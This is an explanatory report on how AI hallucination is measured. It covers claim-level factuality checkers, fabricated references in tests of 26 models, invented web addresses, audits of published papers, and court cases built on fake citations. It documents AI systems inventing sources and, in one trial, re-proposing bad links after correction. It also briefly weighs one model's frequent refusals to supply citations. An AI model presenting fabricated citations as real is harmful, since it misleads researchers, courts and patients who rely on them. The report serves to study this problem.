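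The results are better suited to tracking change. In November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Later leaders on the original test reached 33, in results from Artificial Analysis, and then 44. Fable's 67 is on the revised test, where models scored 2 points lower on average than on the original. Google's Argon was 5 percentage points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but it gave about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions, down from about 22. Since accuracy fell, most of that improvement must have come from guessing less.

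### Splitting a long answer into claims

A biography or a medical explanation has no single reference answer, and it can be mostly right. Evaluators therefore usually split it into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to be true or false on their own, and check each one. Consider this answer:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910.

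Suppose an answer about Marie Curie makes four claims: her place of birth, her year of birth, her physics prize and her chemistry prize. Only the last is wrong, because it misdates the prize, which she won in 1911. The answer scores 75% if an evaluator counts individual claims, but an evaluator who counts whole answers would mark it as containing an error.

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, made this method popular. For an answer $y$ that contains the set of claims $A_y$, the score is

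$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported}]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if a reference source, such as Wikipedia, supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's score is the average over its answers.

This formula measures precision, the share of the model's claims that are correct, and does not account for what the model left out. If the answer had stopped after "Warsaw", it would have scored 100%. Adding "Curie was a scientist" and "Curie worked in France" to the original would raise its score from 75% to 83% without fixing the error. Many evaluators therefore also report recall, which measures how much of the relevant information an answer includes.

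A fixed reference source cannot cover every topic, so later checkers searched the web. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) has a language model write up to five search queries for each claim, taking earlier results into account. The model then judges whether the results support the claim. But SAFE uses only the short snippets on the results page. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may therefore reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the source page, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

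The choice of checker can change the result a lot. In *FactBench* (2024), an older comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57% on one set of prompts when checked with FActScore, 67% with SAFE, 76% with VERIFY (the benchmark's own method) and 87% with Factcheck-GPT. A claim-level score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checker produced it.

### Long answers with and without search

HalluHard is a test of long answers in conversations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

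To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the three non-programming subjects and sampled up to five claims from each answer. Their checker searches the web for each claim, opens full pages and PDFs, and stops when it has enough evidence or has searched five times. A claim fails if the checker cannot find the cited work, if the citation gives incorrect details, or if the work does not support what the model attributed to it. The published rate is failed claims divided by claims checked.

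This measures grounding more than factuality, since a true statement fails if its citation does not support it. The rate for programming counts whole responses, and a response fails if it contains a single invented package, function or installation command. The overall average therefore combines a share of claims with a share of responses.

| Failure rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
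|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases (claims) | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions (claims) | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines (claims) | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming (responses) | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average failure rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by over a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. Nearly all of Opus's improvement came from research and medical questions. Its failure rate rose slightly on programming questions, as did GPT-5.2-thinking's on legal questions.

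Search helped models find real works more than it helped them report the contents correctly. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. The cited works still failed to support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to the models being unable to open PDFs from the links they found.

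Answers that needed citations tended to get worse as conversations grew longer. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, probably because the model builds on its own earlier text. Programming answers tended to improve over a conversation, as follow-up questions became narrower. More reasoning did not reliably reduce errors. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

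In a separate experiment, researchers asked models 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers that the researchers had invented and others about real but obscure ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented, and they struggled more with the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can switch off a model's default of declining.

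These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the difficulty of the questions matters at least as much as the model. OpenAI reported that hallucination rates for the GPT-5 family could be as low as about 1% without browsing on LongFact, a set of questions about well-documented topics. GPT-5-thinking had an average failure rate of 64.8% on HalluHard, also without search.

Models with web search now answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web access. In a closed-book experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 49% without a consistency check. The setups differ, but search probably explains most of the gap.

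*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages a model's accuracy on four tests: Parametric (closed-book knowledge), Search (questions answered with a search tool), Grounding (answers based on a supplied document) and Multimodal (questions about images). Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that its own Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8% and that no model reached 70%. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on Search and 35% lower on Parametric. The average is convenient for ranking models, but good recall can offset weak grounding, so the Grounding score is more useful to someone who wants answers from supplied documents.

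### Errors in the measurements

Language models do most of the grading, and they make mistakes too. To test their checker, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The checker agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time, and another checker, SAFE, 81.8%. If the checker's errors lean in one direction, they could shift a failure rate of 30% by several points. Ten answers are also too few to show much about the checker's accuracy in law or medicine.

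Short answers are easier to grade because the grader has a reference answer, but the choice of grader still matters. Jackson and colleagues originally chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades matched those of human graders more closely than three alternatives' did, and Artificial Analysis now uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A grader may also make the same factual error as the model it is grading. This is a bigger risk in tests like HalluHard, where the grader must determine what a source supports.

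The reference answers can also be wrong. Researchers estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have incorrect reference answers. A model with 95.1% accuracy misses 4.9%, so more than half of its apparent mistakes could be errors in the test. The same problem affects AA-Omniscience when a model makes very few errors. If one reference answer in 100 were wrong, it could account for a quarter to a half of Argon's 2 to 4 wrong answers. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors.

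A high score may also reflect memory of the test, if the model's training data included web pages that contain the questions. Artificial Analysis removed from its test the 600 questions it had published with the original version, and it keeps most of the current ones private. At the launch of version 1.1, it compared 86 models on the private questions and on a newly released public set. The average scores differed by only 0.2 points, which shows that the two sets were equally difficult at that point. The comparison cannot rule out future leaks, but it makes them easier to detect, because a model trained on the public questions should do noticeably better on those than on the private ones.

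Claim-by-claim checking also has gaps. HalluHard's checker extracts only claims that come with a citation, so it does not count false claims without one. Sampling the same number of claims from each answer stops long answers from dominating the results, but a model can still improve its score by sticking to claims that are unlikely to be wrong.

A set of true claims can also mislead. "The drug halved the risk of stroke" may be accurate when the risk fell from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a checker would pass it even if the answer never mentioned how small the risk was. Splitting an answer into separate claims can hide a mix-up like the one between the two men called James Vincent. If an answer gives one man's date of death and the other's conviction, a search may find support for each claim, although no such person existed.

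## References to works that do not exist

Checking whether a claim is true can take hours, but checking whether a cited paper exists usually takes a minute or two. Researchers have therefore counted fabricated references on a larger scale than any other kind of false statement, in one case across 111 million references. The counts still need careful interpretation because a reference can be partly real. For example, a reference with a real title and invented co-authors passes some checks and fails others.

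### How a model composes a reference

A closed-book model writes a reference the way it writes any other text, adding one piece at a time to fit what is already there. Suppose a nurse asks for a study showing that night shifts raise blood pressure. The training data contain many titles about shift work, so the model can easily produce a title like "Rotating night shifts and hypertension in hospital nurses: a prospective cohort study", whether or not the paper exists.

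Author names seem to come from the same kind of association. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that names in apparently invented references were 22.2% less likely than names in real ones to match any known researcher, so some of the people are invented too. Names that did match tended to belong to prominent researchers, with 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

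The journal and the year are easier to guess, since most fields have few obvious journals. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the invented articles always carried the names of real journals.

The identifier is the hardest part of a reference for a model to get right. It is usually a DOI, which is a permanent code for a publication, or a number from PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers. The digits have no connection with the paper's subject, so a model that hasn't memorised them can only guess. PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so a made-up number of the right length often belongs to another paper. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model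 that gave the exact title of a published study on cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

The model doesn't look anything up during this process, so a correctly formatted reference is no evidence that the work exists. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) showed this in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* by asking four older models for references from a limited range of recent years, typically the last five. With this restriction, the share of references that the researchers could confirm as real fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Yet at most 2.6% of any model's references had a date outside the range. The models followed the instruction about dates and kept the format, but they could supply few real papers from those years.

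Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models questions without requesting sources, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that the prompt causes models to fabricate references and that the problem is not intrinsic to them. That seems too strong, because anyone who wants a reference has to ask for one, and a model could still decline.

### A test of 26 models without search

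Topaz and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test of this behaviour. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked models to supply its title, authors, journal, year and identifier. The 26 models came from eight developers and were released between March 2023 and May 2026. None had web search. After excluding 359 empty or broken replies, the researchers had 24,518 responses.

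A program then searched for every title in four indexes (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar), and the researchers checked each near-match by hand. The grading did not use a language model, which avoids one source of error in the previous section's tests.

| Outcome | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title belongs to a real paper, and an identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
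| Partial match | The title belongs to a real paper, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | The title matches nothing in the four indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 1.7% |

The average includes some old and very small models, such as Ministral 3B, which fabricated 98.4% of its references and produced none that could be verified. The five models released in 2026 did clearly better, but their fabrication rate was still 35.3%.

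Even the verifiable references had many mistakes. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors was right in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. This may be because other papers often cite a work as "Smith et al.", so the first author's name appears in the training data far more often than the other names.

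| Model | Verifiable references | Authors right, among the verifiable references | Right in every field, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

The three models found real papers about equally often, so a test that checked only titles and identifiers would have given them similar scores. No model got every field right more often than Opus 4.6. Across all 26 models, 14.9% of responses were right in every field, compared with 31.8% for the 2026 models.

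Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of requests, but it declined 52.1% of them. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were therefore fabricated (10.2 out of 47.9). Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0%, so a reference from Opus 4.8 was more likely to be fabricated than one from Sonnet 4.5.

Per 100 requests, Opus 4.8 supplied about 38 real papers and 10 invented ones, while Sonnet 4.5 supplied at least 84 real papers and 13 invented ones. Declining requests may have lost many real references while preventing few invented ones, but these figures compare two different models and cannot show what Opus 4.8 would have written if it had answered every request. A refusal is also useful because it sends the user to a library database. Opus 4.8 told users that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information, which was a fair description.

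Of the 69 passages, 50 had contained a fabricated reference when published, so the researchers could test whether models repeat fabrications already in circulation. The models almost never did. Their fabricated titles bore little resemblance to the published ones, and the identifiers overlapped in 0.1% of cases. A blacklist of known fakes would therefore catch few new ones.

Those 50 passages may also make the test harder than ordinary use, since some of them could be claims that no real paper fits well. The task generally has a large effect on how often models invent references. Naser asked for references on a topic, which lets a model cite whatever it remembers best, and GPT-5-mini invented only 11.4% of them. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8%, so a model can still invent most of its references on an easier task.

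### Invented web addresses

Search removes much of this problem, as the HalluHard results showed. But a model with search can still write a web address that wasn't in any of its search results.

Rao and colleagues examined the web addresses that ten systems cited in answers to 100 research questions. Eight of the systems were models with search, and two were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

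A program requested each address as a browser would. If the site returned an error or did not respond, the program looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive that has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s. An archived copy shows that the page once existed, so the researchers counted the address as a dead link. If the archive had no copy, they counted the address as hallucinated. They left out responses with error code 403, because these usually come from working sites that block automated visitors. When they opened a sample of these pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live or blocked.

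| System | Addresses checked | Did not load | No archived copy, apparently invented | Archived copy, dead link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

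Across the ten systems, the share of web addresses that were apparently invented ranged from 3% to 13%. The Gemini agent cited about 113 addresses per report, so an average report contained about 15 that had probably never existed. The agent also had one of the best quality scores on the benchmark that supplied the questions.

Dead links are in some ways a good sign, because a system that searches the web will sometimes get an out-of-date entry from its search index. About two-thirds of the OpenAI agent's failures were dead links. GPT-4o with search had no dead links, and its failed addresses had no trace in the archive, which suggests that it was writing them from memory or assembling them from familiar parts. Rao and colleagues think the Gemini agent may have blended the addresses of pages it had retrieved, but they could not see inside either company's system to confirm this.

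The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved will look invented once it goes offline. Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds, mainly because they excluded blocked pages, some of which may be dead. But gaps in the archive inflate the rates, and it is not obvious which effect is larger. An invented address can also load, for example when a site redirects every unknown address to its home page.

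In a second set of answers, to questions written by experts in 32 fields, 8.2% of 168,021 web addresses did not load. For some models, the failure rate varied widely by field. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

### Checking links and references

The obvious remedy is to test each address before the reader sees it. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program called urlhealth that sorts addresses into live, dead, probably hallucinated and unknown. They gave it as a tool to three models answering 435 of the expert questions. Each model could check its own addresses, replace those that failed and check again.

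| Model | Links that failed without the tool | Links that failed with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

All three rates fell below 1%, an impressive result for so simple a program, but they are probably a little too low. In another count in the same paper, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses were labelled as probably hallucinated. The program also could not classify 10–20% of addresses, mostly because sites blocked it or asked for payment. In an audit of unclassified addresses from the earlier answers, 11% were actually dead. If the same held here, the true failure rates would be around 2 percentage points higher, still much lower than before for all three models.

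How well the tool works also depends on the model using it. In a preliminary trial, the small model gpt-5-nano called the checker and then proposed the same bad addresses again, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. About 7.5% of its final links were not live. As future work, Rao and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid this by having software, rather than the model, restrict links to pages the system has opened.

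Bibliographic references need a different check. Software can look up the title in an index, follow the identifier and compare the authors, journal and year with the index's record. Topaz and colleagues go further and recommend copying the whole record from the index, so that the model cannot fill in the co-authors itself.

Looking up titles works well only for clear cases. Zhao, Tang and Qian had their program sort references into existing, fabricated and unresolved. When people rechecked a sample of 100, 31 of the 32 that the program had classified as existing were real. But the program left between 36% and 61% of references unresolved, depending on the model and the prompt. Of the 35 unresolved references in the sample, people judged 16 to be fabricated and 4 to be real, and could not settle the other 15. A publisher that used such a program would still need someone to check the unresolved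 references.

When no index is available, agreement between models, or between one model's repeated answers, can serve as a rough filter. In Naser's data, 95.6% of works that at least three models cited were real, as were 88.9% of works that one model cited in at least two of its repeated answers. The consistency check in the section on guessing uses the same idea and has a similar weakness. Models agree mostly on famous papers, so the filter would tend to throw out obscure real ones. None of these checks shows that a source supports the claim attached to it.

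### Invented references in published papers

Laboratory tests measure how often models invent references. To find out how often invented references remain in researchers' papers, Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before journals review them: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). They also included a sample of journal articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research.

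The researchers searched for each title in large scholarly databases, removed items such as news articles that those databases do not cover, and looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They did not label any single reference as fake, because some real references always fail to match due to typing errors or obscure sources. Instead, they measured the share of references without a match before language models came into wide use, which had been fairly stable until late 2022, and counted only the later increase above that share as hallucinated. If 10 references in every 1,000 had no match before and 14 have none now, the estimate is 4 hallucinated references in every 1,000.

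| Collection | Estimated share of invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate from these trends that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The data stop in August and the estimate relies on the trends continuing to the end of the year, so "roughly 150,000" would better reflect its precision.

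The method cancels out ordinary citation errors as long as their rate stays constant. But if something else increased unmatched references after 2022, the method would count those as hallucinations too. Language models are the most likely cause, because the steepest rise began in mid-2024 and the estimated rate was higher in fields and individual papers whose prose showed more signs of AI writing.

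Most of the increase came from papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match, not from a few very bad papers, as one would expect if authors accept a model's suggestions and check only some of them. In a survey that Rao and colleagues cite, 87% of researchers said they always verify references from AI, but 42% copied reference entries without checking them. The rate was higher for small teams. Researchers whose papers had invented references also had far fewer earlier publications than comparable authors, 62.1% fewer on arXiv.

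Existing safeguards stop only some of these references. Moderators at arXiv do not routinely check reference lists, but the manuscripts they rejected had an estimated 2.2% rate of invented references, about 4.5 times the rate among accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of the invented references got through, because moderators accept most submissions. Zhao and colleagues then checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references. An estimated 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing.

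Publishing an invented reference also makes it harder to detect later. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even when it has no copy of them, and a growing number of these entries match no real publication. A student who searches for an invented title may therefore find it listed. The study's own method has the same weakness, since it accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it.

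### The *Lancet* audit and the argument over retraction

In 2026, Topaz and another group of colleagues published an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers as a letter to *The Lancet*. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they flagged individual references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that 1 paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, roughly a tenfold rise in about three years. In total, the team found more than 4,000 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate was 57% higher in review articles, which researchers use to find out what is known, than in other papers.

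Both audits show that invented references are increasing, with a sharp rise in mid-2024, but their estimates of the rate differ. The *Lancet* total is about 0.004% of the 97.1 million references that the team could verify, while Zhao and colleagues put the rate in PubMed Central at 0.27% for August 2025. Part of the gap arises because the *Lancet* figure averages over earlier years, when the problem was smaller. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in method. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article points out that the *Lancet* team excluded about 23% of references because they had no working identifier, and invented references may be especially common in that group. The same reader searched for papers that cite both a "J. Doe" and a "J. Smith" and found more than 300 suspicious articles. The *Lancet* figure is probably best read as a minimum.

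Specialists had other objections. The team used AI to separate fabricated references from real ones with harmless differences, such as shortened titles, and validated this step on 500 records. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious but said the letter gave too little detail about how the AI system worked and how the team corrected its errors. Her objection is reasonable, because fabrications made up so few of the references that even a small rate of false alarms could inflate the total. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it gave a reference in a passing remark the same weight as one that a paper's conclusion depends on.

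People disagree about whether the same distinction should decide what journals do. In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that a journal should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They write that authors take responsibility for the whole paper, and that retractions might make others check their references more carefully. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health would base the decision on the reference's role in supporting the results. Topaz takes a similar view and would retract a paper whose conclusions depend on fabricated references. One paper in the audit, on urinary surgery, had 18 fabricated references out of 30. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, and for those Topaz thinks a correction may be more proportionate.

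Part of the disagreement is about what a retraction is for. An invented source in the introduction of a sound experiment is weak grounds for retraction if the purpose is only to warn readers that a paper's findings are unreliable. The case is stronger if retraction is also meant to enforce care, because nobody can have read a paper that does not exist. A fabricated reference is some evidence that nobody checked the manuscript properly, though it does not prove that the data are bad.

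At the time of the audit, in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts to their authors when references look doubtful, and usually rejects a manuscript if more than a small proportion of its references are doubtful. PLOS said it was exploring automatic screening. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references before peer review begins, which would take less work than arguing about retraction afterwards.

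### Invented cases in court

In an early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York attorney for submitting a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison expected the heavy publicity to deter other lawyers from doing the same, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that expectation naive.

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, but it also contains some decisions in which AI use was "alleged but not confirmed". Most entries involve fake citations. The database held 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,545 on 4 June 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations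 in legal filings* (2026). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. It has therefore grown by about five cases a day since June.

These numbers do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. They also depend on how often judges notice and write about the problem. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list of confirmed and suspected cases in the United Kingdom, which reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Many lower courts never publish their decisions, so the real number could be much larger.

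Most of the British cases involve people who represent themselves, according to the *Guardian*. But professionals make the same mistake. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, describes a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister based an argument on a ruling that did not exist.

In the October 2026 case *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), a boy challenged the decision of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to prosecute him for something he had allegedly done at the age of 11. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the judgment records that a senior prosecutor decided on 21 April 2026 to continue the prosecution. The prosecutor's written reasons referred three times to *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, a case that does not exist. The Chief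 Crown Prosecutor confirmed the prosecutor's decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered that the case was invented only after the CPS disclosed the written record on 7 October.

The prosecutor said she had meant a different, real decision from 15 years earlier, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), an account of the *Guardian* report in the Ukrainian legal publication Закон і Бізнес. The two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome. The *Guardian* understood that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. If so, she may never have opened a chatbot, since search engines now often place an AI-written answer above their results.

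In July, LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reported that the CPS had also cited two fake cases in earlier submissions to the High Court.

Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers who cite invented cases still win because they were right on the merits, although their credibility is "in tatters". In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), New York judge Linda Kevins warned that fake citations waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party, and may harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote.

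Courts have one advantage over journals because the other side has a strong reason to look up every authority. The boy's lawyers found the fake within two weeks of receiving the document, while a paper with an invented reference can pass several reviewers who have no such motive. But this check is weaker when the opponent has no lawyer, and it was impossible during the months when the CPS did not disclose its reasons.

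Judges have mostly responded with penalties. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned that lawyers who misuse AI could face penalties ranging from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings or referral to the police. AFP describes a case in which a US judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training. Some rules now also require citations to be checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule requiring filings to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Paying for specialist software does not remove that duty. The library also cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools with retrieval. After the *LYC* case, the CPS reminded its staff to take citations only from reliable legal sources.

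## Citations that do not support the claim

A cited work may exist but not support the claim it is cited for. On HalluHard's research questions, this was the main remaining error once models could search the web.

### Two measures of support

Citation recall is the share of an answer's factual statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Both definitions come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), the audit of AI search engines mentioned in the first section.

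Suppose an answer about a bridge makes four statements and has five citations, A to E:

| Statement | What the cited pages contain | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931 | A gives the date; B is about another bridge | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It is 400 metres long and carries two railway tracks | C gives the length; D gives the number of tracks | Yes, by C and D together | 2 of 2 |
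| It cost £2 million | E describes the bridge but gives no cost | No | 0 of 1 |
| Repairs closed it in 1987 | No citation | No | none |

Citation recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%. A system could raise its recall by citing twenty pages after every sentence, but its precision would fall. It could also reach perfect precision by citing a source for only one easy sentence. Both metrics measure grounding, not whether a statement is true.

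Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023, and 34 people judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). YouChat's recall was 11.1%, and the average without YouChat would have been 65%.

Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%, but the judges found its answers the least helpful. It often copied sentences from the pages it cited. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution that the sources supported but that did not answer the question. The correlation between precision and helpfulness was −0.96, but it is based on four systems, whose average helpfulness ratings ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62 out of 5.

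### Google's answers to health questions

The largest recent audits examine AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above ordinary search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote a marking scheme for each question. Google produced an overview for 96.4% of them.

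The researchers divided the overviews into 24,060 statements. About half (12,175) had citations the researchers could check, and another 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. The rest were headings, conversational text, or statements they could not settle because they could not retrieve a cited page.

A classifier called HallOumi compared each checkable statement with its cited pages and classified 47.1% of the statements as supported. To test the classifier, the researchers labelled 100 statements by hand, and their labels matched HallOumi's on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the researchers labelled the statement as supported and HallOumi did not, so 47.1% is probably too low.

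The hand-labelled sample makes it possible to correct for this. People judged 67 of the 100 statements to be supported. HallOumi recognised 51 of those 67, or 76%, and wrongly approved 3 of the other 33, or 9%. If $p$ is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should approve 76% of that share and 9% of the remainder:

$$0.76\,p + 0.09\,(1-p) = 0.471$$

Solving this gives $p$ as about 0.57, which matches the published estimate of 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction depends on only 100 statements.

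The 56.7% covers only statements with a citation. If uncited factual claims count as unsupported, as they do in citation recall, the figure falls to about 40%, excluding statements that the researchers could not settle. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages did.

Some overviews cited no sources. This was true of 6.4% of overviews for low-risk questions, 8.1% for medium-risk questions and 17.6% for high-risk questions, which included possible emergencies. Question length may explain part of this pattern. Questions whose overviews had no sources averaged 73.5 words, compared with 40.5 for the others. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, which are closer to ordinary searches, only 5.8% of overviews had no sources, and the gap between high-risk and other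 questions was smaller.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' marking schemes. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points (89%) were for missing content rather than false statements. But physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22.2% of those overviews contained at least one such claim.

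Better-supported overviews were no more accurate or complete. The correlation between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01. Overviews without sources averaged 40.4% and those with sources averaged 39.2%, so readers could not have used the presence of citations to pick out the better answers. Mistakes by the classifier and the grader could hide a weak relationship, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

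Agnoli and colleagues suggest several explanations. The web pages may be out of date or disagree with medical consensus. Gemini may rely more on what it learned in training than on the pages. Or it may write an answer first and then look for pages that match it. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Why another audit found far fewer errors

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) got a much more favourable result in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, about two-thirds on sport and entertainment, and received 7,583 overviews. Of the 98,020 claims they checked, 11.0% were unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to its own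 source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

Even 11.0% may be too high, because the researchers did not download the social media pages that some overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused false alarms, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

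The contrast is greatest on health, which was the best-supported topic in this audit, at 94.8%. Several differences in method could contribute:

| | Agnoli and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 3,611, typically about 31 words long | 278 trending searches, of which 74 produced an overview |
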